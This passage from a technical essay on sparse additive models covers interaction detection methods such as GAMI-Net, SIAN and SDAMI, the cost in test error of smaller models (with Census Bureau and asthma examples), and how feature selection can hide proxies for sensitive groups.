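2. Add the curves to an empty model in that order, measuring the validation loss each time. Keep the shortest list whose loss is within 1% of the lowest.
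3. For every pair with at least one surviving feature, fit shallow trees to the errors that the curves leave. Keep the 20 best pairs.
4. Train a network for each of these pairs with the curves held fixed, and prune the pairs as in step 2.
5. Retrain everything that remains.

To stop heat maps from absorbing curves, training penalizes the absolute value of the average of f_j · f_jk. Suppose x1 and x2 are independent, each equally likely to be −1 or +1, and the curve for x1 is f_1(x1) = x1. A heat map equal to x1·x2 has a penalty of 0, while a heat map equal to x1 + x1·x2 repeats the curve and has a penalty of 1.

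In a test with 100 features and 10,000 cases, the simulated formula had curves for two features and pairs involving four others. GAMI-Net kept six curves and two pairs, whereas an EBM kept 100 curves and 20 pairs. GAMI-Net's four additional curves are correct because the paired features also have individual effects. For example, one pair was 3·sin(2π·x3·x4), with features between 0 and 1, and averaging it over x4 leaves an effect of x3 that belongs in a curve.

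SIAN, the method of Enouen and Liu, uses an ordinary neural network to propose combinations. The network trains on all the features and then serves as a function f to probe. For a pair, SIAN switches each feature between its value in a real case (a or b) and a baseline value (a′ or b′) and computes

f(a, b) − f(a′, b) − f(a, b′) + f(a′, b′)

The measured interaction is zero if the effects of the two features simply add up. For f = x1·x2, switching both features between +1 and −1 gives 4. SIAN squares this number, scales it by the size of the changes and averages it over validation cases. It considers a pair only if enough of its individual features passed a threshold, and it can continue to triples in the same way. It then trains a new additive model with a small network for each selected combination. On intensive-care data with 30 features and 435 possible pairs, the selected model had 45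 plots in total, all of which Enouen and Liu printed on a few pages.

Hung, Lin and Calhoun (2025), in *Sparse Deep Additive Model with Interactions*, look for features that matter only through interactions. Their method, SDAMI, relies on what they call an effect footprint, the average contribution of an interaction at each value of one feature:

m_j(x) = E[ f(interacting features) | x_j = x ]

For x1·x2 with independent features spread evenly from 0 to 1, the footprint of x1 is 0.5·x1, a slope that a method fitting only curves can detect. SDAMI therefore runs SpAM, the group lasso method for curves, and keeps every feature with a nonzero curve. It then runs a group lasso on the curves and pairs of those features to separate main effects from interactions. If the screening keeps 20 of 1,800 features, SDAMI considers 190 pairs instead of 1.6 million. The last stage trains a network for each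 main effect and, in the standard version, one network for all the interacting features. If there are more than two such features, a single heat map can't show what that network does, but a variant keeps the pairs separate.

One simulation, with 150 cases and 150 features, was meant to contain only interactions. SDAMI found 60% of the true effects and almost no false ones. But each pair term was e^(sin x1 + cos x2 − 1), and its footprint for x1 (its average over x2) runs from about 0.2 to 1.5, so individual features had strong average effects too. NODE-GAM, a neural model with only single-feature curves, had an error of 0.52, against 0.46 for SDAMI. GAMI-Net's error was 5.85, but the lasso's was only 0.61, so GAMI-Net's training more likely failed for a reason other than its hierarchy rule.

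### A pair with no main effects

A harder case is y = x1·x2, where the two features are independent and each is equally likely to be −1 or +1. The average outcome is zero for either value of x1, and the same holds for x2, so both curves are flat and neither feature shows an effect on its own.

| Method | Can it find this pair? | What else can defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| EBM | Yes, since it keeps all features and ranks all pairs | Any true model with few features, because it keeps every curve |
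| ELAAN-I | Yes, for a charge of αλ0 | Weak pairs in small samples; curves that a heat map can absorb |
| ELAAN-H | Yes, but it also pays for two flat curves | Several such pairs, each with its own features |
| GAMI-Net | Only if pruning happens to leave x1 or x2 | More than 20 true pairs, at the default setting |
| SIAN | Yes, if the first network learned it | Too little data for that network; features so correlated that a curve can replace the pair |
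| SDAMI | No, because the screening removes both features | Footprints too faint to detect |

SIAN also has a hierarchy rule, but it does not exclude this pair, because SIAN scores a single feature while holding the other features fixed. Switching x1 from −1 to +1 changes the outcome by 2 or −2, depending on x2, and the square is 4 either way. Enouen and Liu prove that, when the features are like these and the function is known exactly, a feature's score includes every interaction that contains the feature.

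Hung and colleagues argue that such exact symmetry is rare in practice, since real features are usually correlated or unevenly distributed, but they acknowledge that it may be a problem for yes-or-no features. A footprint can also be too small to find. If both features equal +1 in 60% of cases, each has a correlation of about 0.2 with the outcome. With 150 cases and 148 irrelevant features, at least one irrelevant feature will usually have a larger correlation by chance.

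Testing every pair directly avoids the need for a footprint. Echarghaoui and Tibshirani (2026), in *Univariate-Guided Interaction Modeling*, do this for linear models. For each pair, they regress the outcome on x1, x2 and the product x1·x2, and record the product's p-value. They sort the p-values and, in the simpler version of the rule, keep the pairs whose p-values fall below the largest gap on a logarithmic scale. Hierarchy is optional, and they recommend omitting it when the features in a pair may lack main effects. In data on HIV drug resistance with 69 mutations (2,346 pairs), the final model had 24 main effects and four interactions.

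This test would easily find y = x1·x2, but it tests only for interactions that are linear in each feature. If the features are independent and uniformly distributed from −1 to 1, it would miss the outcome (x1² − 1/3)·x2, which has no main effects and no correlation with x1·x2. A fitted surface can represent such an interaction, but it needs about 25 coefficients for each candidate pair instead of one.

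## What a smaller model costs in test error

Each curve or heat map that an analyst leaves out makes a model easier to read and may make its predictions worse. To measure the effect on predictions, the analyst fits models of many sizes and plots their test error against the number of features. The error usually falls steeply over the first few features, then flattens, and sometimes rises as the last features are added.

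### Why the error falls, flattens and rises

For squared error, the average error on new cases has three parts:

expected test error = σ² + bias² + variance

The noise σ² is the part of the outcome that no model can predict. Bias is the systematic error of a model that lacks something it needs, such as a feature or a curve that can bend sharply enough. Variance comes from fitting the curves to a limited sample, since another sample would give slightly different curves. Adding a feature can lower the bias, but it also adds coefficients to estimate. In a least-squares fit with n training cases and far fewer coefficients, T extra coefficients add about σ²T/n to the variance. The feature improves predictions only if it lowers the squared bias by more than that.

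The first features reduce the bias a lot, partly because they capture some of the effect of correlated features not yet in the model. Suppose y = x1 + x2, where both features have variance 1 and their correlation is 0.8. Either feature alone explains 90% of the variance of y, and the other adds only 10%. If the two were uncorrelated, as in the earlier example, each would contribute 50%. The error therefore levels off sooner when the features overlap more.

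Test error rises once each additional feature lowers the squared bias by less than it adds to the variance. The number of features at which this happens depends on the amount of data. With a noise variance of 25 and ten coefficients per curve, a feature has to lower the squared bias by 0.25 when there are 1,000 cases, but by only 0.0025 when there are 100,000. In a large dataset, the model with the lowest error may therefore have too many features for anyone to interpret. With only 406 training houses and 50 noise features, the ℓ0 model of house prices described earlier did best with seven features. The error rises faster when features are chosen by searching, because a useless feature selected from many candidates fits the training noise unusually well. Shrinkage slows the rise by flattening the weak curves.

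The same trade-off applies to the flexibility of each curve, which Ibrahim and colleagues varied in their simulation with seven known terms. With 100 cases, ELAAN-I had a lower error with five coefficients per curve than with ten (0.174 against 0.220), but with 1,000 cases its error was more than three times as high with five as with ten (0.045 against 0.014).

They also prove a general version of the trade-off for additive models with pairs. With high probability, and up to constant factors, the prediction error of their estimator is at most

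min over f of [ squared distance between f and the truth + λs · roughness(f) + λ0 · number of terms in f ] + σ² [ n^(−2/3) + log(e·p) / n ]

Here f can be any smooth additive model with a limited number of terms, and p is the number of features. The theorem requires λs to be above a minimum, but it doesn't assume that the true function is additive or sparse. If 30 features matter but a model with five comes close, f can be that five-feature model, and the bound includes its distance from the true function as error.

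### Choosing a size

An analyst can measure the cost of a smaller model as follows:

1. Split the data into training, validation and test sets.
2. On the training set, select features at many sizes, for instance by lowering λ0 in steps.
3. Refit each selected model without λg to undo the flattening.
4. Compute each refitted model's error on the validation set, along with the standard error of that figure.
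5. Choose a size by a rule fixed in advance.
6. Measure the chosen model's error on the test set, once.

The following numbers are invented. A model predicts the length of ambulance journeys in minutes, using 6,000 journeys for training, 2,000 for validation and 2,000 for testing.

| Features | Training error (mean squared) | Validation error (mean squared) | Typical validation error in minutes |
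|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 29.9 | 30.2 | 5.50 |
| 5 | 24.9 | 25.5 | 5.05 |
| 10 | 23.4 | 24.6 | 4.96 |
| 20 | 21.9 | 24.3 | 4.93 |
| 40 | 20.7 | 25.3 | 5.03 |

The training error keeps falling as features are added, but the validation error is lowest, at 24.3, with 20 features. Suppose the standard error of that estimate is 0.8. The one-standard-error rule, which Chouldechova and Hastie used for GAMSEL, selects the smallest model with an error of at most 24.3 + 0.8 = 25.1, which has ten features. An analyst whose readers can manage only five curves would fix the budget at five and report the increase in error, which is about 5% in squared error, or seven seconds on a typical journey. An analyst who chooses the ten-feature model and finds that its test error is 24.9 should publish that figure.

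The one-standard-error rule doesn't show that the smaller model is equally good. The standard error of 0.8 describes the uncertainty in one model's error, but both models predict the same 2,000 journeys and tend to make large errors on the same difficult ones, so the difference between their errors is usually much more certain than either error alone. The rule also allows less simplification as the data grow. With 100 times as many validation journeys, the standard error would be 0.08 and the rule would pick 20 features. People can't read more plots just because the dataset is larger, so a fixed limit on the number of features makes more sense when the purpose of selection is readability.

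Plotting the whole curve requires many fits, which makes some methods too slow for large problems. In the census study below, ELAAN-I averaged 1.8 minutes per setting, whereas GAMI-Net took about three days on eight processors to fit a model with 500 pairs. At those speeds, fitting 20 model sizes would take about 36 minutes with ELAAN-I and about 60 days with GAMI-Net.

### Selecting features before cross-validation

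When there are few cases, analysts often use cross-validation instead of a separate validation set. A common mistake is to select the features using all the cases and cross-validate only the final fit.

An analyst has 100 cases with an outcome and 1,000 features that are pure noise. With 100 cases, the correlation between two unrelated variables has a standard deviation of about 0.1, so about ten of the features will correlate with the outcome more strongly than 0.26, positively or negatively. The analyst keeps those ten and cross-validates a linear regression on them. Because the analyst also used the held-out cases to choose the features, the chance correlations tend to hold in those cases too. The model will appear to explain roughly a third of the variance in cross-validation, but on new cases it would do slightly worse than predicting the average.

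The remedy is to repeat the selection in every round, using only that round's training cases. The ten features then change from round to round, and the apparent accuracy disappears. The result estimates how well the whole procedure predicts, including selection. The analyst runs the procedure once more on all the training data to get the final list of features. If cross-validation also chooses the model's size, a final test set is still useful.

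### Why the Census Bureau did not adopt the winning models

The US Census Bureau has had to decide how much accuracy to give up for a simple model. The Bureau predicts where few households will return their forms so it can plan advertising and home visits. Ibrahim and colleagues cite a 2009 Bureau estimate that each extra percentage point of self-response saves about $85 million.

In planning the 2010 census, the Census Bureau used a hard-to-count score, described in *The U.S. Census Bureau Mail Return Rate Challenge* (Erdman and Bates, 2014). The score has twelve features, such as the percentages of renters and of vacant homes. An area gets between 0 and 11 points for each feature, depending on its rank in the country, and its score is the sum. This is an additive model with twelve step functions whose heights the Bureau set by rule instead of fitting them to data.

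In 2012 the Census Bureau held a public competition to predict the share of households in each block group (a small area within a census tract) that mailed back their 2010 census form. There were 244 entrants. The winning model had 342 features, and the top three entries all combined large numbers of decision trees.

The Bureau had hoped to turn the winning model into a new score, but the model relied on data from outside the Bureau's own database and was hard to interpret. Some of its strongest features, such as response rates in neighbouring areas and the margins of error of survey estimates, also gave planners nothing to act on. A planner who knows that neighbouring areas have low response rates still doesn't know whether an area needs forms in Spanish or help from local organisations.

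Erdman and Bates instead fitted a linear regression to the 25 highest-ranked features that planners could act on, and used its prediction as the low response score. At block-group level it explained 56.1% of the variance, while a regression on the twelve older features explained 45.5% and had a 25% higher mean squared error. The gap reflects the choice of features as well as their number. Only seven of the twelve are among the 25, and the Bureau had originally chosen the twelve from research into why censuses miss people.

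The 25 features came from a model trained on largely the same return rates that were later used for cross-validation. This is the mistake described above, but it does little harm here because, with 217,417 block groups, chance correlations have a standard deviation of only 0.002. Choosing measurements before splitting the data was much riskier in the gene activity study described earlier, which had only 120 rats.

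### Errors and feature counts in the census study

Ibrahim and colleagues tested whether additive models could predict survey response more accurately than linear regression while remaining interpretable. They used the Census Bureau's 2019 Planning Database, which has about 74,000 census tracts and 500 variables. The outcome was the percentage of households that responded on their own to the Bureau's American Community Survey. They removed location variables, margins of error and stand-ins for the outcome, such as the existing low response score. This left 295 features, which form 43,365 pairs.

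The first version of the study used one random split, with about 58,000 tracts for training and 7,200 each for validation and testing. A later version used 20 random splits and reported these errors, in percentage points of the response rate:

| Model | Features used | Root-mean-squared error | Increase over ELAAN-H |
|---|---|---|---|
| ELAAN-H | 133 | 6.425 | – |
| EBM | 295 | 6.475 | 0.8% |
| Additive lasso | 285 | 6.548 | 1.9% |
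| ELAAN, curves only | 184 | 6.566 | 2.2% |

ELAAN-H, the estimator that requires a curve for every feature in a heat map, used fewer than half as many features as the EBM and had a lower error. The lower error may not be due to using fewer features, since the two models also fit their curves and choose pairs differently. The curves-only ELAAN used 101 fewer features than the additive lasso, and its error was only 0.018 percentage points higher, a relative increase of 0.3%.

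A gap of 0.018 points could be partly noise. In the first version of the study, the standard error of a model's result on a single test set was about 0.08. Testing the models on the same tracts and repeating the splits makes the comparison more precise, but a difference this small would hardly affect how the Bureau plans a survey. That version also tested XGBoost, a package for boosted trees, and a neural network, both using all 295 features. Their errors were 6.440 and 6.501, and Ibrahim and colleagues judged the sparse models that included pairs comparable to them.

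Much larger differences between models can also have modest practical effects. Ibrahim and colleagues divided the tracts into fifths by actual response rate and checked how often each model put a tract in the right fifth. For the first fifth, the additive model with pairs was right 85.3% of the time and a linear lasso 84.4%. For the second fifth, they were right 59.4% and 56.6% of the time, respectively.

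### Cutting the census model to a readable size

ELAAN-H uses fewer than half the features but still has 133 curves and 255 heat maps. Spending a minute on each plot would take almost six and a half hours.

The most accurate models are so large partly because the dataset is large. With 58,000 training tracts, about ten coefficients per curve and a squared error of about 41, one more curve adds only about 0.007 to the variance. A feature can therefore be worth including even if it reduces the typical error by less than a thousandth of a percentage point. Because the error curve is so flat, it is also hard to determine which size has the lowest error. ELAAN-H selected 131 curves and 173 heat maps in the first version of the study, and almost the same number of curves but 82 more heat maps in the later version.

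With 40 curves, ELAAN predicted as well as a sparse linear model with 145 features, though less accurately than the 184-curve model. The linear model may have needed so many features because it can approximate a curved relationship only by combining several related ones.

In another experiment, the researchers consulted Census Bureau staff to cut the list to 40 features, including those in the low response score. The best lasso model with straight lines and products of features had 37 lines and 555 products. The most accurate additive model, from ELAAN-I, had eight curves and 92 heat maps, for a total of 100 plots. ELAAN-I needed three curves and 33 heat maps to match the lasso's test error.

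Ibrahim and colleagues also show how to limit the model to fewer than 20 main effects. They list the 19 that enter first as the penalty falls, including measures of poverty, health insurance, ethnicity and English proficiency. They describe the loss of accuracy as "a little" and plot it without stating a number. But this limit doesn't apply to the number of heat maps. The most accurate ELAAN-I model in the first version of the study already had only 16 main effects, together with 174 pairs. It would be more useful to readers to know how much test error rises when the model has fewer than 20 terms in total, or fewer than 20 features, but Ibrahim and colleagues don't report either figure.

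The Bureau itself has kept to linear regression but has allowed many more coefficients. Larsen, Garcia Trejo and colleagues (2025), in *Continuing to Revise the Census Bureau's Low Response Score*, compared four models of response to the 2020 census:

| Model | Terms | R² |
|---|---|---|
| The 25 original features | 25 | 0.737 |
| Nine more features | 34 | 0.779 |
| Effects that vary among nine regions | 305 | 0.814 |
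| Effects that vary among states | 1,634 | 0.827 |

They recommended the largest model. They calculated R² on the same tracts they used for fitting, which favours that model. But with about 83,000 tracts, a rough correction for overfitting lowers R² only from 0.827 to 0.820 and from 0.814 to 0.812. The largest model would probably still predict best on similar tracts, but it might not in the next census. Between 2010 and 2020, the Census Bureau added online response and redrew boundaries, and the pandemic affected participation. Neither this correction nor a random split of tracts accounts for such changes.

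The score that the Bureau released has fewer features. The Census Bureau's *Updating the Planning Database With the 2020 Census Contact Strategy and Low Response Score* (2026) lists 19, all from the 2020 census, and describes a model that allows for differences between states. The Bureau has not yet published the method, but if most of the 19 features have a separate slope in each state, the model has hundreds of coefficients. The Bureau is also working to bring back features from the American Community Survey. It has many to choose from, since the tract file of the Census Bureau's *2025 Planning Database* has 531 columns.

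### A steeper price in asthma data

In some datasets, test error rises much more when the model is very small. Colen, Werner and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to model pediatric asthma exacerbation from multiple risk factors*, predicted daily asthma visits to a children's hospital and its affiliated clinics in coastal Virginia. Their data covered 10,250 visits from 42 zip codes between 2018 and 2023, with measurements of air pollution, weather, neighbourhood conditions and COVID-19 cases.

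Their sparse method starts with 83 candidate terms: the measurements, their squares and pairwise products, and indicators for each weekday and month. It fits all the terms, deletes those with coefficients below a threshold, refits and repeats. They tried 25 thresholds, which gave models ranging from fewer than ten terms to all 83. The smallest models were less accurate than a linear baseline with 28 parameters. Accuracy improved with more terms but levelled off at around 40.

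| Model | Parameters | Test R² | Average error, visits per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear baseline | 28 | 0.270 | 2.94 |
| Sparse model | about 45 | 0.399 | 2.64 |
| Neural network | about 73,000 | 0.645 | 2.04 |

Part of this large increase in test error comes from counting coefficients instead of features. The linear baseline has only twelve features (ten measurements, the weekday and the month). But the weekday and month together need at least 17 coefficients, so a model with fewer than ten terms can't fully include both. A group penalty would count each of them as one feature. The experiment therefore doesn't show how much accuracy a model with ten whole curves would lose.

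Adding more terms of the same kind would not close the gap with the neural network, because accuracy had already levelled off. Colen and colleagues suggest adding other kinds of function to the candidates. They kept each zip code entirely in either the training or the test data, so the test errors are for places the model had not seen. But they used these test results to choose the size of the sparse model, which biases its R² upward, though probably only slightly, because models of similar size performed about equally well.

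### Searching for low error and low complexity together

*Genetic Generalized Additive Models* takes a different approach and searches for a range of compromises at once. It uses a genetic algorithm, which maintains a population of candidate models and repeatedly combines and alters the better ones. In each candidate, a feature is absent, a straight line or a spline. The search looks for models that no other candidate beats on both prediction error and a complexity score:

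complexity = 0.70 · (average width of the curves' confidence intervals) + 0.30 · (share of features in the model)

The experiment used the eight features of the California house price data and five random seeds. From each search, the researchers picked the model with the lowest error, the one with the lowest complexity, and the one at the "knee", the best trade-off between the two. The table shows averages over the seeds, with errors in units of $100,000.

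| Model | Test error (RMSE) | Compared with the full spline model | Complexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest error | 0.652 | 3% lower | 0.28 |
| Full spline model, eight curves | 0.673 | – | 0.44 |
| Knee | 0.683 | 1% higher | 0.11 |
| Lowest complexity | 0.734 | 9% higher | 0.05 |

The lowest-error model beat the full spline model on every seed, so some simplification improved predictions. The knee model was worse than the full model on three seeds and better on two. The simplest model was worse on all five, by between 3% and 20%. Because that range is so wide, a single split could have made the same degree of simplification appear to increase error slightly or substantially.

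The complexity score is a poor guide to the number of plots, because 70% of it depends on the confidence intervals. A straight line often has a narrow interval even where the true effect is curved, so a precise but wrong fit can get a good score. The scores are also hard to reconcile with the formula. Each of the eight features should add at least 0.0375, so a model with a score of 0.05 can have only one. Yet the simplest models had an average error of 0.734, about the same as the 0.728 that Agarwal and colleagues measured for linear regression on these data. A single curve is unlikely to do that well, so the researchers may have calculated the score differently than they describe. They don't list how many features each model kept, so we can't tell how much test error rises with each feature removed.

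## What a selected subset can hide

When two features carry much of the same information, a selection method often keeps one and removes the other. The remaining feature's curve then absorbs part of the removed feature's effect, but the plot doesn't show this. A reader who finds no curve for race or sex may conclude that these features don't affect the predictions, even though a proxy carries their effect.

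### A missing curve and its stand-in

Suppose a lender trains a model to predict the scores that its staff gave past applicants. The applicants belong to two ethnic groups of equal size, A and B. Staff took off 4 points for belonging to group B and 6 points for living in a certain district, where 90% of group B and 10% of group A live. All other differences between scores are noise, and the scores have a total variance of 100.

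| Features in the model | Effect of group B | Effect of the district | Average gap between groups | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | −4 | −6 | 8.8 | 77.4 |
| District only | – | −9.2 | 7.4 | 78.8 |
| Group only | −8.8 | – | 8.8 | 80.6 |

Dropping ethnic group from the model raises the error by only 1.9%, so even a modest penalty per feature removes it. The effect of the district then grows from 6 points to 9.2. Group B makes up 90% of the people inside the district and 10% of those outside it, so the district's effect now includes 0.8 of the group's 4-point effect (6 + 4 × 0.8 = 9.2). The average gap between the groups is still 84% of what it was in the full model, but it is harder to see because the model no longer has a curve for ethnic group.

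The added error falls mostly on people who are unusual for their group. The short model scores members of group A inside the district 3.6 points lower than the full model does, and members of group B outside it 3.6 points higher. Everyone else's score differs by 0.4 points. Those two sets of applicants are one tenth of the total but account for 90% of the added squared error.

Chang and colleagues make the same argument about race and zip codes. They also show how much the choice of algorithm can matter, using COMPAS, a dataset of 6,172 criminal defendants in Florida with six features for predicting who will reoffend. A spline model showed large differences by race, but the best-first EBM described earlier showed almost none and was slightly more accurate.

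### Dense and best-first models on small groups

To measure how many features a fitted model relies on, Chang and colleagues proceed as follows:

1. Remove all the curves, leaving only the intercept, and record the test error.
2. Put back the curve that lowers the validation error most, and record the test error again.
3. Repeat until all the curves are back.
4. Rescale the errors to run from 100 down to 0, and compute the area under the line as a percentage of the whole plot.

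The measure is about 50 if every curve contributes equally and close to 0 if one curve among many makes nearly all of the contribution. Across ten datasets, it averaged 20.4 for the ordinary EBM and 16.2 for the best-first version. On COMPAS the two were close, at 18.3 and 17.0.

The researchers then compared the two models' losses within groups, on COMPAS and on Adult, a set of 1994 census records used to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000. The loss is cross-entropy, the average of −ln(q), where q is the probability the model gave to the actual outcome. The last column shows the effect of removing race from the ordinary EBM.

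| Group | People | Ordinary EBM | Best-first EBM | Change | Change after removing race |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS, all | 6,172 | 0.586 | 0.589 | +0.5% | +0.1% |
| Black | 3,175 | 0.591 | 0.595 | +0.7% | +0.1% |
| White | 2,103 | 0.590 | 0.590 | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Asian | 31 | 0.470 | 0.500 | +6.5% | +6.1% |
| Native American | 11 | 0.571 | 0.558 | −2.3% | +1.4% |
| Adult, all | 32,561 | 0.265 | 0.279 | +5.3% | +0.2% |
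| White | 27,816 | 0.277 | 0.291 | +5.2% | 0.0% |
| Black | 3,124 | 0.163 | 0.171 | +5.4% | +1.0% |
| Indian/Eskimo | 311 | 0.204 | 0.219 | +7.1% | +5.6% |
| Other | 271 | 0.137 | 0.164 | +19.1% | +1.0% |

Chang and colleagues conclude that sparse models can be unfair to rare groups. This is plausible because these groups contribute so little to the overall loss that a method minimizing it can drop a feature that matters only for them. Asian defendants, for example, make up 0.5% of the COMPAS data, so a 6.5% rise in their loss adds less than 0.03% to the overall loss.

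But the figures for the smallest groups are weak evidence. Each test set contained 15% of the data, or about five Asian and two Native American defendants. The study averaged five random splits but gave no error bars for groups. A drop from 70% to 61% in the probability given to the true outcome for one of those five Asian defendants would account for the whole 6.5%. Even the 19% rise for "Other", with about 41 people per test set, could come from one person whose probability fell from 60% to about 20%.

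Percentages also exaggerate changes in groups whose loss was already low. On Adult, women's loss rose by 7.4% and men's by 4.8%, but the absolute rise was smaller for women (0.011) than for men (0.015). The rise for the Indian/Eskimo group, 0.015, was about the same as for white people. The rise for the "Other" group was still larger than these, at 0.027. But removing race from the ordinary EBM raised that group's loss by only 1%, so a missing race curve can't explain most of its 19% rise.

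The results for sex are based on many more people. Removing sex from the ordinary EBM raised women's loss on Adult by 5.8% and men's by 1.5%, and the absolute rise was also larger for women. On COMPAS, loss rose by 1.0% for 1,175 women and by 0.1% for men. Deleting a relevant feature can therefore hurt one group more than another, but these results don't show that using fewer features does so in general.

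The closest later work is not a replication. Lyu, Turcan and Wilder (2026), in *Population-Robust Feature Selection via Generalized Welfare Optimization*, choose one set of features for several populations, each of which then trains its own model. Swaroop, Krishnamurti and Wilder's *Distributionally Robust Feature Selection* (2025) had already done this to protect the worst-off population. The newer method lets the analyst decide how much protection to give. If u_i is population i's improvement over a model with no features, it looks for the set that maximizes

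(average of u_i^α)^(1/α)

With α = 1 this is the ordinary average, and lower values of α give more weight to populations that benefit little. Suppose one feature set gives two populations improvements of 0.9 and 0.1, and another gives them 0.6 and 0.3. The first set scores higher at α = 1 (0.50 versus 0.45), but the second scores higher at α = −1 (0.40 versus 0.18).

Lyu and colleagues tested sets of six features. On Adult, split by race and sex, the worst-off group's squared error fell by 0.021 with their method and by 0.020 with features from an ordinary lasso, a difference well within the noise. The selection method mattered far more when they used internet searches for symptoms to estimate COVID-19 hospital admissions in 43 states. Features selected by boosted trees on the pooled data lowered the error by 0.617 on average but by nothing in the worst state. Their method lowered it by 0.731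 on average and by 0.333 in the worst state. A feature set can therefore work well on average and be useless for one population. The main comparison has no model with all the features, so it doesn't measure how much harm selection itself does.

### How often each feature is selected

A final model also doesn't show how close the choice of features was. Counting how often the method selects each feature on resampled data does show this, as in the study of gene activity in rats. Meinshausen and Bühlmann (2008), in *Stability Selection*, turned such counts into a selection procedure:

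1. Draw a random half of the cases.
2. Run the selection method on that half and record which features it selects.
3. Repeat many times.
4. Keep every feature whose share of selections is at least π.

*Controlling false discoveries in high-dimensional situations* (2014) applies stability selection to boosting. It repeats the inventors' recommendation to use 100 random halves of the data and a selection threshold π between 0.6 and 0.9.

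If the method selects q of p candidate features per half on average, then

expected number of irrelevant features kept ≤ q² / ((2π − 1) p)

With 4,000 candidates, q = 20 and π = 0.8, the bound is 0.17. With 40 candidates, q = 8 and π = 0.9, it is 2, which is a weak guarantee for a model with eight curves. The bound also assumes that the method does better than random guessing and treats all irrelevant features alike. *Variable selection with error control* (Shah and Samworth, 2011) drops both assumptions by using the two halves of each split. Its bound applies to the number of kept features that the original method would rarely select, and these are not necessarily the irrelevant ones.

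Meinshausen and Bühlmann tested stability selection on 115 bacterial samples with activity measurements for 4,088 genes, after shuffling the values of all but six genes. A lasso tuned by cross-validation selected 14 of the shuffled genes. Stability selection picked four of the six unshuffled genes before any shuffled one.

Near-copies of a feature cause trouble because the method may select a different one each time, so each is selected less often. Faletto and Bien (2022), in *Cluster Stability Selection*, prove this for a simple case with two equally good measurements of a hidden cause and one weaker feature. In large samples, the lasso selects the weaker feature almost every time and each of the two measurements about half the time. With a threshold of π = 0.6, the procedure would discard both measurements of the most important cause. They propose grouping similar features and counting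 how often the method selects at least one from each group. The analyst can then average the features in a group, which predicts well but requires measuring all of them, or keep only the one selected most often.

Even if a method selects the same feature every time, that feature can be a proxy for one it leaves out. With 100,000 loan applicants, a method limited to one feature would select the district in nearly every half of the data and the ethnic group in none.

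### Models that fit almost equally well

An analyst can keep the data fixed instead of resampling it, and examine the Rashomon set introduced earlier, where θ is the limit on the loss. In the loan example, a limit 1% above the lowest error admits only models with both features. At 2%, the district-only model also qualifies, and at 5%, so does the group-only model. The 5% set shows that either feature can largely replace the other, but this conclusion depends on the chosen limit.

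For additive models the set is infinite, because every coefficient can vary slightly. Zhong and colleagues approximate it for curves made of bins. With the bins fixed, the loss near the best coefficients β* is roughly

Loss(β) ≈ Loss(β*) + ½ (β − β*)ᵀ H (β − β*)

where the matrix H describes how sharply the loss curves upward. The models with a loss of at most θ then form an ellipsoid, the many-dimensional version of an ellipse:

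(β − β*)ᵀ H (β − β*) ≤ 2 (θ − Loss(β*))

The algorithm starts from this ellipsoid and adjusts its centre and shape to make it as large as possible, drawing sample models from it and penalizing those that exceed θ. This adjustment took between 300 and 1,100 seconds on three datasets. To study curves with fewer steps, the algorithm merges neighbouring bins by requiring their coefficients to be equal. The models that meet this requirement form a slice of the ellipsoid, which is also an ellipsoid and takes less than a millisecond to compute.

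The ellipsoid is widest where there are few cases. If the other coefficients stay fixed, the coefficient of a bin with a hundredth as many cases can move about ten times as far. Zhong and colleagues used the ellipsoid to examine a sudden dip in the intensive-care model's curve for oxygen uptake, near a value of 330. Of 10,000 models sampled from the ellipsoid, 7,012 had the dip, and some of the others had an upward jump instead. The bin held only 0.012% of the cases, which is about three patients if the dataset was as large as the 24,508-patient version that Chang and colleagues used. That is too few to include everyone whose missing measurement had been replaced by 332, so this result doesn't rule out the earlier explanation for a drop at that value.

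A user can also ask for changes to the model. The examples below use a diabetes dataset and allow a loss up to 1% above the minimum.

| Request | Computation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| How important must a feature be? | Smallest and largest importance in the set | Glucose was the most important feature in all good models |
| Make the blood pressure curve fall steadily | Best model in the set with no upward step | Found in 0.04 seconds, without the jump near 60 |
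| Flatten that jump in a particular way | Model in the set closest to the user's drawing | A small step remained, because the drawing itself fitted too badly |

Since the approximation excludes features that the starting model left out, it can't reveal that a selected feature is a proxy for one of them. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) contrasts methods of this kind, which compute extremes without listing the models, with methods that list them. *From Sequential Nodes to GPU Batches* lists near-optimal linear and logistic models with at most k coefficients. Its branch-and-bound search discards a branch only if every model in it must have a loss above the Rashomon limit, so near-optimal models with different features survive. In a simulation with 1,000 features, the 1,000 best models often used feature 599 in place of feature 600, a truly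 relevant feature strongly correlated with it.

Rudin, Zhong and colleagues (2024) point out in *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* that a user can search such a set for models that do well on another objective, and that computing the set usually takes minutes. That objective could be the loss in a minority group, but choosing among thousands of models by their loss on five people would mostly select models that did well by chance.

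### Auditing a short model

Chang and colleagues recommend dense models for finding bias, so an analyst could inspect a dense model and deploy a short one. In the loan example, the dense model would show the 4-point penalty for group B. EBMs suit this purpose because they fit the features in rotation with small steps, which, as Greenwell, Dahlmann and Dhoble explain, reduces the influence of feature order and eases problems with correlated features. An auditor with hundreds of terms to inspect may have to focus on the sensitive features and their likely proxies.

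The audit describes a different model from the one in use, which has a district effect of 9.2 points rather than 6. The analyst should also compare the deployed model's average predictions for each group, which would reveal the 7.4-point gap. This comparison requires a record of each person's group, even if the model doesn't use it. Publishing the curves would not replace it, because people in the apartment experiments who saw a model's coefficients were no better at catching its large mistakes.

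The analyst can also force a sensitive feature into the model by exempting it from λ0 and λg. This brings the district's effect back to 6 points, but the model now explicitly penalizes membership of group B, which the law may forbid. To avoid this, the analyst can fit the model with the group included and then give everyone the average group effect, −2 points. This reduces the gap between the groups to 4.8 points but raises the mean squared error to 81.4. The remaining gap comes from the district penalty, and the analyst can't tell from the data whether that penalty is fair. Forcing the feature in also helps little when a group has only 31 members, because the estimate of its effect will be mostly noise.

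Reporting the error for each group requires enough people in each group. Suppose the difference between two models' losses varies from person to person with a standard deviation of 0.2. Then an average difference of 0.03, like the one for Asian defendants, is two standard errors from zero only with about 180 test cases from the group. If each test set holds 15% of the data, the dataset would need about 1,200 members of the group. Analysts with less data can pool test results over many splits, but this doesn't add people. Low error also can't rule out bias in the outcome. The lender's staff penalized group B, so a model that reproduces the penalty predicts their scores better.

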